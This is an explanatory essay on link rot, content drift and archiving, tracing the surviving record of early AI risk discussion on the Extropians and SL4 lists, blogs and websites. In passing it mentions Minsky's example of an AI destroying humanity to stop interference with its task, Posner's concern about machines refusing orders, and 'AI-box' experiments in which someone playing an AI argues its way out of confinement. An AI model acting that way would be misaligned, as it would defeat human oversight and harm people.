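# Link rot and lost sources in the record behind AI risk arguments

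## What is the record behind AI risk arguments, and how can a source be lost?

The Extropians mailing list was an email forum, launched in 1991, whose members discussed nanotechnology, cryonics, morality, politics and artificial intelligence. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* is a searchable site that first covered about 130,000 of the old messages. Its programmer found that most of the links in them no longer worked. Each address on the site now has a box icon beside it that leads to the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of dated copies of web pages, though it may not have a copy of that page.

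The list was one of a few places where people first argued at length that machines more intelligent than humans could be dangerous, and asked what people could do about it. The others were a second mailing list, several personal and institute websites, and two blogs. Later books and papers cite this material by web address, so readers who want to check who made a claim, when, and in what words depend on pages that nobody had a duty to keep.

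The ideas behind AI risk arguments are older than the web. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity: A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments*, traced them from Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines would come to dominate humanity, through Alan Turing in 1951, to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". These early texts are mostly books, articles and lectures that were later printed. Muehlhauser ended his timeline at 1993, just before new ideas began to appear much faster. A large part of the record after that is on the web.

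### Where the arguments appeared

The Extropians list owed much of its interest in AI to Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer science professor whose 1993 essay popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity: Humanity's Efforts So Far* (2012), a companion to the timeline, describes how the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people in 1998 to comment on Vinge's essay. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and an open discussion followed on the list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and one of the thirteen, thought that another commenter, Max More, had underestimated how unlike humans an AI would probably be. The disagreement led him to start drafting "Coding a Transhuman AI", which by 2000 had become his first long account of a machine that improves itself and stays "friendly" to people.

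Yudkowsky also started his own lists. In April 1999 he introduced one for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the singularity about. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, called the Extropians list the new list's "original parent" and passed on the complaint that members there said too little about what to do now. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", followed in February 2000. An announcement headed *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* described it as a "topic focus" list for advanced subjects rather than the basics. One of those subjects was how fast an AI would gain power, and Yudkowsky traded comments on SL4 with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, reported that Goertzel expected a friendly AI to grow more intelligent slowly and within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at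 least that it made sense to design for one.

Longer texts went onto websites. In November 1996 Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, told the Extropians about an essay on his own site. The essay argued that humans cannot comprehend minds smarter than theirs and should reach the singularity as fast as possible. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, according to the wiki page *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (Timelines). Its main early text, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), set out the design features that a benevolent AI would need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had joined the Extropians list in 1995, posted papers on his personal site about how soon superintelligence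 might arrive and how humanity could go extinct. Unlike Yudkowsky, he was also building an academic career.

Hanson opened the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily on reasoning, cognitive bias, ethics and AI. In late 2008 they argued there over whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. MIRI collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky's posts were also the first content on LessWrong, a community blog he started in February 2009. Its early AI discussions were largely about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because Yudkowsky thought a friendly AI would need a better decision theory.

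### Why so little of it reached journals

Yudkowsky's working habits partly explain the record behind AI risk arguments. On his personal website, he says that he does not work within the academic system, writes "extremely slowly in formal mode", and found he could write much faster on a blog. Muehlhauser writes that the Singularity Institute long existed mainly to support Yudkowsky's own work. Muehlhauser was running the institute by then, so he had no obvious motive to play down its early work. He adds that, as of March 2012, the institute had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had produced from 2001 through 2011.

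Between 2005 and 2007, Yudkowsky and three collaborators worked on technical problems such as how an AI could reason about itself. They published almost none of it, partly because they did not want to speed up general AI before safety work had made matching progress.

There was also no obvious journal audience. Academics who wrote on "machine ethics" mostly considered how to make less powerful machines behave well, and Muehlhauser describes a significant communication gap between them and the people worried about human extinction. Proposals such as Oracle AI (a system that only answers questions) and Nanny AI (one that would delay the singularity until people understood it better) circulated on the mailing lists long before anyone wrote an academic paper about them. The people worried about extinction were partly responsible for the gap. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that there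 were "no existing major works to cite" on his topic, but Muehlhauser lists more than thirty works that *Creating Friendly AI* could have cited.

Later books and papers on these arguments had to cite the web, because in many cases there was nothing else to cite. For example, the LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, a planning page for an academic article, lists many blog posts from the 2008 debate, followed by pages from the Singularity Institute, with a few book chapters among them. Scholars in other fields cite the web too. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein et al., 2014) points out that scholarly articles typically cited other articles in the age of paper, but now also cite software, blogs, videos and online debates.

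A citation to a journal article is more likely to keep working than one to a blog post or mailing-list message. The article usually has a persistent identifier, such as a DOI, which is a registered name that the publisher can point to a new address when the article moves. The post or message has only its ordinary web address.

### Link rot, content drift and reference rot

An ordinary web address works only as long as someone maintains it. Whoever controls the domain can remove or replace a page without telling the people who have cited it.

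The first of these outcomes is link rot, in which an address that once led to a page now leads to an error or to nothing. When a LessWrong member posted a *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, another reader replied that many of its links did not work. The reader supplied a Wayback Machine copy of one of the texts, "General Intelligence and Seed AI", taken in June 2002.

Content drift occurs when a page changes after someone cites it, even though its address still works. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory's home page, which a paper from August 2009 cites. Copies of the page from May and late August of that year differ dramatically in content and layout. An example from the AI risk record is the Singularity Institute's website, which moved to singularity.org in June 2012. A year earlier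 that domain had shown a registrar's placeholder, and before that somebody's blog. By August 2013 it belonged to Singularity University, a separate organisation, according to Timelines. A link to the home page in a paper from late 2012 would therefore have led to the wrong institution within about a year.

Reference rot refers to both problems as they affect citations. Suppose an article cites two pages, one of which now returns an error while the other has new text. Both references have rotted, but a program that only tests whether links respond would count one failure. An error message at least alerts the reader, but, as Jones and colleagues observe, someone who lands on a changed page has no way to tell that it has changed.

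The usual remedy is a web archive, a service that stores dated copies of pages, called captures. In 2012, Muehlhauser's history already linked to Wayback Machine captures of Yudkowsky's old essays, which led one reader to ask whether the essays would be safer on the institute's own servers.

### Four kinds of loss

A source's text can survive after its link dies, or be altered or partly lost while the link still works. It helps to distinguish four situations, because each needs a different repair and misleads readers differently.

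In the simplest case, no text survives. Some of the earliest conversations about AI risk took place at the MIT AI lab, and Muehlhauser notes that nobody recorded them. Sometimes a second-hand report remains. At a Foresight Institute gathering in 2000, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky attended a talk by Yudkowsky and remarked that a machine told to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, might wipe out humanity to stop people from interfering with its work. Yudkowsky paraphrased the remark in a message of October 2000, introducing it with the words "something along the line of", and in the same paragraph dismissed Minsky's thinking as not having got very far. His account is decent evidence that Minsky raised the example, but not of what Minsky meant by it.

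A text can also be hard to find even though it is still online. For years the complete Extropians archive was on a public server, but none of its messages came up in Google because the server's robots.txt file, which contains instructions for search engines, disallowed indexing. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and former list member, discovered this in 2012 while reading Muehlhauser's timeline. He put up a mirror (a full copy at another address) and announced that he would submit it to Google.

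Altered texts are harder to spot because they look complete. A bulletin in the SL4 archive, Emerson (2004) in *The SIAI Voice*, is dated 18 May 2004, but it gives the institute's web and email addresses at the "intelligence" domain, which MIRI adopted only in February 2013. The footer shows that software regenerated the archive in July 2013. Most likely, someone replaced the old domain name throughout, probably to keep the links working. The change does not affect the bulletin's argument, but a historian who relied on the addresses would date the domain almost nine years too early. The available copy of *Creating Friendly AI*, a text from 2001, also carries the name MIRI.

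Other alterations come from the author. A reader of Yudkowsky's "Staring Into the Singularity" asked about the prehistory of an institute founded in 2000, because the 1996 essay mentioned it. The institute had no such prehistory. The earliest version of the essay that another commenter could find was one Yudkowsky had updated in 2000, with links to the new institute. Small omissions also matter. In one online copy of the April 1999 Singularitarian announcement, the request to bookmark the page includes its address, but in another the sentence breaks off where the address should be.

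Finally, the words may survive without their context, such as the thread, the date, or a later note from the author. For example, a June 1994 notice of Extropians list statistics is in the archive of a different list, Cypherpunks, because Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded it there with a joke about how quiet the Extropians had become since a member named Tim left. The forwarded message contains the statistics but not the conversations they were based on.

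Missing notes do more damage, since they can reverse what a text appears to stand for. In the 1996 announcement, the author urges readers towards the singularity at full speed. On his website, he now asks visitors to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" whose opinions he does not share, but nothing in the archived message points there. A warning does survive for Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999–2000). He sent out version 1.0 on 1 January 2000 and marked large parts of it obsolete that September, and one surviving mirror holds a later version with the warning near the top. Someone who works from a January copy will think the strategy is current, although he dropped it within nine months.

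### Is the history worth the effort?

Dai, who was close to these events, commented under Muehlhauser's timeline that he was not sure the post had been worth the time. He supposed that most LessWrong readers had no strong interest in history for its own sake, and knowing who first came up with an argument did not seem to him to help much in deciding what to do now. He asked Muehlhauser to correct him if he had missed the point.

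Muehlhauser replied that research assistants had done most of the work, and that an accurate history shows how ideas develop and how many people contribute to them. He said this could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and the tendency to revere whoever happens to deliver good information. It could also help people estimate how often others independently reach the same conclusions about AI risk. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that was new to him, but he had not found one, which supports Dai's side.

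There is very little evidence for the claim about hero worship. One reader of the companion history said it had cut their hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 percent, in a comment that ended with a joke. Others thought the piece encouraged hero worship, because it gave Yudkowsky a section and a childhood biography, as a school history book would.

The argument from independence is stronger. When five authors warn of the same danger, their agreement is good evidence if they had never read one another, but it adds little to the original message if they all took the idea from one mailing list. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a 2013 MIRI blog post on the legal scholar Richard Posner, whose 2004 book discussed the risk from AI at some length. According to the post, Posner's analysis appeared to be independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and much of it agreed with theirs, though he worried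 more about machines that become self-aware and decide not to take orders from a "dumber species". Whether to count him as an independent source depends on what he could have read before 2004, much of which was on the web.

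## How fast do web pages and cited links disappear?

To work out what Posner could have read before 2004, a historian has to open web pages that are now more than twenty years old. The traditional estimate of a web page's lifespan is 44 to 100 days. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) traces that estimate to research from 1996 to 2003, when the web was much smaller. Newer studies put the half-life of web pages, the time it takes for half of a group to die, at anywhere from one to ten years. The range is wide because researchers have studied different kinds of pages and defined a dead page differently.

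### Samples of the whole web

One way to measure link rot is to take pages that existed in a given year and try to open them later. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) did this for the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, in *When Online Content Disappears*. They sampled about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023, roughly a million in all, from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies large parts of the web. When they tried to open the pages in October and November 2023, 38 percent of those from 2013 were dead, as were 22 percent of those from 2021 and 8 percent of those Common Crawl had collected that spring.

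Across all years, 25 percent of the pages were dead, 16 percent on sites that otherwise still worked and 9 percent on sites that had disappeared entirely. A working home page therefore doesn't guarantee that a site's older pages still exist. Losses also don't rise steadily with age. Pages from 2017 were less likely to be dead (26 percent) than pages from 2019 (32 percent), probably because the mix of pages in Common Crawl varies from year to year.

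Garg and colleagues, from Old Dominion University and the Internet Archive, took 27.3 million addresses that the Wayback Machine had first captured between 1996 and 2021 and tried them in 2023. They found that 35 percent still led to a live page. For another 25 percent, a server answered but did not supply the page. The remaining 40 percent failed in some other way, often because the domain name no longer existed.

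Home pages had a half-life of 9 years, compared with 1 year for deep links, which lead to a particular page inside a site. The team's conference poster, also called *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), gives half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s, 6 to 7 years for those from the early 2000s, and 6 months to 3 years for those from 2003 to 2021.

The much shorter half-lives of newer pages in these figures may result from how they were calculated. Garg and colleagues calculated the half-lives for home pages and deep links from 7.4 million addresses that were already dead, leaving out pages that were still alive, and the figures by period seem to have the same basis. A page from 2019 that was dead by 2023 cannot have lived for more than about four years, whereas a page from 1997 could have lived for 26. The newest group would therefore have the shortest half-life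 even if pages in every period died at the same rate.

The early group also contains an unusual number of home pages, which makes the early web look more durable than it was. The Wayback Machine holds relatively few pages from the 1990s, so Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) enlarged the sample for the early years by adding the home pages of sites for which they had only deep links, as they explain in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine*.

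Some evidence suggests that links have become more durable, at least in one field. *The continued problem of URL decay* (2022) repeated an earlier study of web links in five health care management journals and found that a significantly smaller share were dead. In *Health Affairs*, the journal with the most links, the share of dead links fell from 45 to 29 percent.

Crawls of German university websites suggest a rate of loss close to the one Old Dominion found. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) compares 15 crawls made between December 2013 and December 2021, and estimates that about 27 percent of addresses turn over each year. At that rate, half of them would be gone after 2.2 years. But an address that drops out of a crawl may still work, since the crawler may have stopped finding links to it.

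### Links in articles and newspapers

Cited pages tend to last longer than pages sampled at random from the web. An author chose each one, usually because it looked useful and reasonably solid.

In *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*, McCown, Chan and colleagues tested 4,387 web addresses from articles published between 1995 and 2004 in D-Lib, an online magazine about digital libraries. They tried each address three times a week for 25 weeks. By the last check, in February 2005, 6 percent of the addresses cited in 2004 were dead, compared with 52 percent of those cited in 1995. This gives a half-life of about ten years. Two earlier studies found half-lives of about four and six years for links in computer science articles. McCown and colleagues suspect that links in D-Lib last longer because digital librarians choose them with more care.

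*A cross disciplinary study of link decay* (Hennessey and Ge, 2013) found something similar in a broader sample of 14,489 addresses, taken from the titles and abstracts of scientific papers published between 1996 and 2010. It estimated a median life of 9.3 years, compared with 2.3 years for the dead pages in the Old Dominion sample. Part of the difference comes from the method, since Hennessey and Ge used survival analysis, a set of statistical techniques that can account for pages that are still online. Part of it probably also comes from the kind of page sampled. An address in an abstract often leads to a database or piece of software that is the paper's main product, so its makers have a reason to maintain it.

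A group that included Martin Klein and Herbert Van de Sompel carried out the largest studies of scholarly links. For *Scholarly Context Not Found*, the group tested more than a million links to ordinary web pages in scientific articles from 1997 to 2012. *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration* (Klein and Van de Sompel, 2015) summarises the results. For articles published in 2012, link rot was 13 percent in the preprint collection arXiv, 22 percent in journals from the publisher Elsevier, and 14 percent in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. For articles from 2005, the figures were 18, 41 and 36 percent.

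The same study is the source of the often repeated finding that one in five scientific articles suffers from reference rot. Among articles that cite ordinary web pages, the share is seven in ten. An article counts as affected if even one of its web links is dead or leads to a page that no web archive captured within 14 days of the article's publication. An article can therefore count as affected even if all its links work and none of the linked pages have changed.

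Jones and colleagues then used the same million references to measure content drift directly. For each one, they looked for the last capture before the article came out and the first capture after it. They kept the reference only if the two texts scored perfectly on four measures of similarity, which made it very likely that the article's author had seen the same text. About 30 percent of the references passed. They compared these captures with the pages that were still live and usable in August 2015, and 76 percent of those pages had changed.

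This figure is also less alarming than it looks, because any difference in the text counts as a change. About 25 percent of the pages cited in 2012 were still identical in 2015, but 60 to 70 percent had a similarity score above 80 out of 100.

John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain describe their Harvard Law School team's 2021 study of links in the New York Times in *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, an article for the Columbia Journalism Review. The team checked for dead links and also had people judge whether pages had drifted. They began with almost 2.3 million links to outside websites, from articles published between 1996 and mid-2019, and tested the 72 percent that were deep links. A quarter of these were dead. The share was 6 percent for links from 2018, 43 percent for those from 2008 and 72 percent for those from 1998.

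Reviewers then checked a random sample of 4,500 links that still worked. They marked a link as drifted only if the page no longer had the information the article had referred to, and 13 percent of the sample had drifted. Counting the dead links as well, roughly 35 percent of the deep links no longer supported the articles that cited them.

The Harvard definition is more useful to a reader checking a claim, since most changes to a page do not affect the cited passage. A historian may need the stricter definition. The SL4 bulletin of 2004 now contains a domain name from 2013. A reviewer would probably have passed it because its argument is intact, but software that compared it with an early capture would have flagged it.

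Even the repositories that universities set up to keep research available can lose their addresses. Macgregor and Davidson (2025), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, classified more than a fifth of European repositories as dead and found about 12,000 scholarly works that refer to material at those addresses. They call some of the repositories "zombies" because the service has reappeared at a new address, often with new software, but the old links do not redirect there. Material in a zombie repository may still be online, but the citation does not lead to it.

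### How many dead pages survive in an archive?

Sawood Alam, who leads research on the Wayback Machine, looked up 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study to see how many the archive had captured. The results appeared in April 2026 in the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*, which sorts pages into four states by whether they are live and whether an archive has a copy.

| | The Wayback Machine has a capture | No capture |
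|---|---|---|
| **The page is live** | Preserved: 56% | Endangered: 18% |
| **The page is dead** | Rescued: 16% | Vanished: 10% |

About a quarter of the addresses were dead, but only a tenth had vanished, meaning they were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine. A single capture would preserve the endangered pages, which are still live but have no copy there. The analysis covers only the Wayback Machine, so counting copies in smaller archives might reduce the vanished share a little.

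The summary at the top of the Internet Archive's post gives Pew's figures for dead pages, then says the Wayback Machine has rescued "roughly 15% of those otherwise dead pages". This sounds as though 85 percent of the dead pages were lost. The body of the post correctly says that the Wayback Machine holds about 38 percent of the dead pages from 2013. Dead pages are also 38 percent of the 2013 sample, so the rescued ones are 0.38 × 0.38, or about 15 percent, of all the pages sampled from that year. Nearly a quarter of the 2013 pages were dead and not in the Wayback Machine. It is an odd mistake for the Internet Archive to make, because it makes the archive look much less useful than it is.

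The Wayback Machine had copies of about half of the dead general web pages from 2013 to 2023. The share is probably lower for older pages, because the Wayback Machine has imported recent Common Crawl data, the source of the Pew sample, and so has almost all the dead pages from the last three years.

Still, Hennessey and Ge got a similar result in 2013, when they found that the Internet Archive had copies of 47 percent of their dead scientific links. They also found that the best predictor of whether it had a copy was how many folders deep the address was, with pages near the top of a site the most likely to be archived.

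Jones and colleagues report a higher loss. For 18 percent of their references, they found neither a live page nor a capture that they could confirm matched the text the author had cited. Some of those pages do have captures, so the 18 percent includes pages that the Internet Archive would call rescued. Jones and colleagues therefore overstate the loss when they write that "any trace of these references has vanished".

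### What a half-life can predict

Half-lives make it possible to estimate how many pages of a certain age should still be live. If half of the remaining pages die in every period of h years, the share that survives after t years is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

A page from 2001 is 25 years old in 2026. With a half-life of 6.5 years, the middle of Old Dominion's range for the early 2000s, it has been through 25 / 6.5 = 3.85 half-lives. The formula therefore gives it a 2^(−3.85), or about 7 percent, chance of still being live. The chance is just under 6 percent with a half-life of 6 years and just over 8 percent with 7 years, so the exact half-life does not matter much here.

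The formula assumes that the risk never changes. With a half-life of 6.5 years, about 10 percent of the remaining pages disappear each year, regardless of their age. Deep links do not follow this pattern. Among the dead ones in the Old Dominion sample, Garg and colleagues found a median life of 1.3 years, but 4 percent had lasted for more than a decade. With that median, the formula would leave only 0.5 percent after ten years. The true gap must be larger, since these figures leave out all the deep links that are still alive.

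The formula is much more accurate for home pages. Their median life was 8.8 years, so the formula predicts that about 21 percent would last more than 20 years, and nearly 20 percent did.

The half-life formula goes wrong when a group contains both fragile and durable pages. Suppose half of 1,000 pages have a half-life of one year and the other half have a half-life of 20 years. About 500 pages are left after 3.2 years, so that is the half-life of the whole group. The formula then predicts fewer than five survivors after 25 years. About 210 would actually survive, because the fragile pages disappear early and the durable ones keep disappearing at their own slower rate.

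So 7 percent is too low for a page that has already lasted for years. The formula gives a page from 2001 that was still live in 2015 a 31 percent chance of being live in 2026, and a durable page would have had a better chance than that. Almost half of the addresses that the Wayback Machine first captured between 1996 and 2000 were still live in 2023, although the added home pages raise that figure.

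Cited links fit this picture less well. The full Harvard report, *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web* (2021), describes a nearly linear increase in link rot with age, and McCown and colleagues found that about 5 percent of the original links died each year. If the same number of links dies each year, the risk to each surviving link rises, since losing 5 links out of 50 is a higher rate than losing 5 out of 95. But both studies compared links from different years instead of following one set as it aged. Links from the 1990s may have done badly because of where people put pages then, not because links become more fragile with age.

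### Why the studies disagree

Chapekis and colleagues found that 38 percent of pages from 2013 were dead. In the year of that study, Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for improving search rankings, reported that 66 percent of links from 2013 were dead, according to Garg and colleagues.

Some disagreements of this kind come from the definition of a dead page. Chapekis and colleagues chose a deliberately cautious definition, counting a page as dead only if its domain could not be found or its server returned one of nine error codes. A page whose server was merely too slow to answer did not count as dead. The Old Dominion study counted nearly every kind of failure, including pages that returned the code for "Forbidden", which Chapekis and colleagues treated as live.

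Redirects can also make a lost page count as live. When the Old Dominion team first tried their addresses in June 2023, only 15 percent opened directly, and another 40 percent redirected to a different address. About half of those redirects ended at a working page, which brought the total counted as live to 35 percent. The working page was not always the right one, however. Many sites send visitors to the home page when a deeper page is gone, and 489 of the old addresses led to the YouTube video used in the "rickrolling" prank.

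A similar problem is the "soft 404", a page that displays a "not found" message while its server returns a success code. Software that checks only the code will record the page as live. Chapekis and colleagues counted soft 404s as accessible, and neither McCown and colleagues nor the Internet Archive tested for them, so all three will have missed some dead pages. The Old Dominion poster, *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, reports preliminary evidence that soft 404s did not inflate its count of live pages.

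Studies can also overcount dead links when a server is briefly down. One day in October 2004, the number of dead links in the D-Lib study jumped, mainly because of trouble at the US National Science Foundation's website, and then fell back. A study that checked only on that day would have recorded those pages as lost.

Estimates also depend on whether researchers count dead links or the pages that contain them. Chapekis and colleagues found that 11 percent of the reference links on English Wikipedia were dead, but 54 percent of articles had at least one dead reference.

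The choice of pages probably makes the biggest difference to estimates of how fast pages disappear, and Garg and colleagues doubt that an unbiased sample of the web is possible. Samples from an archive omit pages that were never captured. Every address in the Old Dominion study came from the Wayback Machine, so the study can't be used to estimate how many pages have vanished without an archived copy.

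The Internet Archive tried to reproduce the Harvard study without the original data, using 88,000 links from 2013 New York Times pages saved in the Wayback Machine. It found that 40 percent of the links were dead, but only about 2 percent were both dead and missing from the Wayback Machine. However, as the Archive acknowledges, the Wayback Machine is more likely to have a page if it also has the article that links to it. Common Crawl has a milder version of this problem, because its sample leaves out pages that disappeared before any crawler found them.

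None of these samples resembles the mailing lists and personal sites where people first argued about AI risk. The nearest match is a group of 262 addresses in the D-Lib study that contained a tilde (~), which at the time usually marked a personal page on a university or company server. By February 2005, 52 percent of them were dead, compared with 30 percent of all the addresses that McCown and colleagues tested.

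## What survives of the mailing lists?

A mailing list has an advantage over a personal web page because every subscriber receives a copy of every message. When a list's online archive disappears, a subscriber may still have the messages, and people have restored many old archives from private mailboxes.

Extropians and SL4, the two main lists in the AI risk record, have lasted better than most web pages of their age. Several sites have copies of the Extropians messages from July 1996 to April 2003, and Wei Dai has put up a mirror of SL4. The largest gap is the first five years of Extropians, which nobody has published. Evidence about what survives of the smaller lists is patchy.

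### Who kept the Extropians messages?

The public archive of the Extropians list starts in the summer of 1996. On 25 July, Max More (1996) told subscribers in *The Extropian Principles* that the list had moved to a new server and that their posts were now appearing in an archive. More was president of the Extropy Institute, which ran the list. The archive was at lucifer.com and consisted of web pages made by Hypermail, a program that turns each email into a page.

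Muehlhauser copied the messages from lucifer.com in 2012, while he was writing his history. He uploaded only those from 1998 onward because he believed subscribers had agreed to keep the earlier ones private. Dai then made his mirror because the lucifer.com server had kept the messages out of Google. He also found messages from 1996 and 1997 in the archive, and asked why Muehlhauser thought they were private. More's announcement suggests they were not. New posts were going straight onto a public website by July 1996, so Muehlhauser's cut-off was probably about eighteen months too late.

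Dai put the mirror on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing software projects, which hosts it for free. Anyone can copy the files from there, so the text no longer depends on lucifer.com or Dai's domain name.

Another website, diyhpl.us, has at least two versions of the archive. The program Hypermail generated the pages of one version on 1 November 2002. The other includes *extropians by date* (1999), an index that the program Critmail made that December. It lists a message headed "Re: Preventing AI Breakout". A web forum called Javien also had a copy of the archive. *Re: META: List Focus*, a message from 2001, describes browsing the list there because deleting unwanted messages from a mailbox had become too much work.

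The most convenient copy is the searchable site from 2026, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. Its first 130,000 messages came from some 2,000 people. Adrian Tymes, who had posted to the list both before and after it moved to a new platform in 2003, told the site's programmer about a second archive with the later messages, which brought the total to 256,000. Readers can browse by thread, author and topic. The programmer tidied up the way the emails quote one another, so the site is better for finding messages than for quoting them.

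### The first five years

It is unclear whether the messages from before July 1996 still exist. On 3 August 1996, in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, More told a member that there was "no archive for the first five years of the list". Less than three weeks later, in *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*, he wrote that he had almost all of the old messages, so by "no archive" he must have meant no public one. He said he would be delighted if someone picked out good posts and asked the writers for permission to make them available.

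The confusion came up again in June 1999, when list member Harvey Newstrom told Yudkowsky that nobody had archived the list's early days. Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria and asked, "and you dumped it in the trash?!?" More told him to relax, writing in *Re: Nextropians* (1999) that he had "practically all of it since it began in 1991 or 1992" and believed at least a couple of other people did too.

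The cryptographer Hal Finney, a prominent member of the list, wrote in 2006 that much of the early discussion "has been lost" because of the list's policy of near-secrecy, as quoted in Turing Church's newsletter article *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* also reports that much of the list is gone and that no complete archive exists.

For 1999, More is the better witness because he was describing files he had. His message does not show that the files lasted until 2006, let alone until now. But it does mean the early messages are unpublished rather than known to be lost, so historians should ask More and other early members about them before giving up.

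The missing years matter for the history of AI risk because the unpublished part would include the members' first reactions to Vinge's 1993 essay and anything Bostrom wrote in the months after joining in 1995. A few fragments are public because someone forwarded them elsewhere, such as the list statistics Wilson sent to Cypherpunks in 1994. The Extropy Institute's printed magazine is much better preserved. Turing Church has a complete set of scans, issues 1 to 17, although the text of some issues is not yet searchable.

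In 1998 the institute announced that it would split the list in two. According to *META*, the existing list would become Extropians-Open, and a new one, Extropians-Select, would be only for current members of the institute. If the Select list went ahead, its messages may be a second unpublished set, absent from the public archive.

### How long is the gap in 2003?

The old list had what Tymes calls "technical hiccups", and its members started a new one, extropy-chat, on another platform. Tymes told the programmer of the searchable site that the new archive begins about a year and a half after the old one ends.

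The true gap is much shorter. Turing Church dates the start of the new archive to October 2003. Dai's mirror of the old archive has a message from 11 April 2003, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale* (Hughes, 2003), which lists the talks at a forthcoming conference, including one by Bostrom on human dignity and another on AI as a legal entity. The gap cannot be much longer than six months, and it is shorter if the old archive has later messages.

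Even six months may overstate what is missing, because members would have sent fewer messages if the old list was down for part of that time. Any messages they did send should still be in some members' mailboxes, since many of the same people went on to post to the new list.

### The attempt to close SL4

The SL4 archive has about 21,300 messages, beginning in February 2000. By 2011 hardly anyone was posting, and in March the writer Gwern Branwen suggested formally closing the list. After a muted response, he followed up with figures showing that LessWrong was about a thousand times more active. He wanted to turn off posting and offer all the emails as a single download. He noted that the Internet Archive already had the messages up to February 2009.

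On LessWrong, one reader was happy for posting to end but asked for the archive to stay online so that people could keep linking to individual messages. A download would have preserved the messages but not the links to them. The reader mentioned several worth having, including Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky and Justin Corwin's reports on his "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.

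RIPE, a European forum for people who run internet networks, moved its db-wg mailing list to a new archive in July 2024. It kept the old pages online so that existing links would still work, with a notice telling visitors where to find newer messages (*The db-wg Archives*).

Another person asked why the SL4 archive could not stay where it was, since it consisted of plain web pages and did not need the list to be active. Gwern replied that the domain name alone would cost at least $8 a year. He expected the total to exceed $600 by 2070 and doubted that Yudkowsky would pay that much to keep the site going. He guessed that sl4.org would be gone by 2030 at the latest. Although the yearly fee is small, keeping the domain would require someone to remember to pay it every year for decades.

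Dai offered instead to import the whole archive into Google Groups, which he thought was likely to stay accessible for the foreseeable future. He needed the raw mailbox file of original emails, but his own copy only went back to 2002. In May 2011 somebody put a compressed copy of the archive on Dropbox, but it contained scraped web pages rather than the emails, and Dai wanted to avoid converting the pages back if he could. He had asked Yudkowsky for the raw file a few years earlier and had no reply.

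The raw mailbox file for the SL4 archive may well have survived. Hypermail normally builds its pages from such a file, so whoever used Hypermail to regenerate the archive in July 2013 probably had one.

This could also explain how a domain name from 2013 got into an SL4 bulletin from 2004, since somebody could have replaced the old name in the mailbox file before running Hypermail. The mirror also gives the institute's address as intelligence.org in Yudkowsky's signature on a June 2004 SL4 message, in which he explained that a friendly AI should act on what humankind would decide if it knew more and thought faster. A message he sent to SL4 two years later also survives on the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's personal pages at the University of Wisconsin, and the signature in that copy has the older address, singinst.org. These are two different messages, so they don't prove that anyone edited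 the first, but it would be odd for Yudkowsky to have used the new address in 2004 and the old one in 2006. Comparing Hibbard's copy with the same message in the SL4 archive would be a more direct test.

Some time after the closure discussion, another LessWrong user offered to pay for a version of the SL4 archive that was easier to read, such as a single file. A volunteer wrote a short program to download every message page from sl4.org and join them into one 128-megabyte web page, which crashed one browser and made another very slow. A mistake in the program also left stray codes in place of line breaks and apostrophes throughout the text. Another user recommended copying the whole site, then converting the pages into a mailbox file with an existing tool.

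If sl4.org disappears by 2030, as Gwern predicted, Dai's mirror should keep most of the text available. But every link to its messages would stop working, and readers would need to know about the mirror to find them.

### What does a scrape leave out?

A mailbox file stores a list's emails one after another, along with their headers, the lines at the top that record where each email came from and where it was going. Archive software uses some of the header information to make web pages but usually displays little of it. A scrape of those pages has the text of the messages but may lack much of what a historian would use to date and order them.

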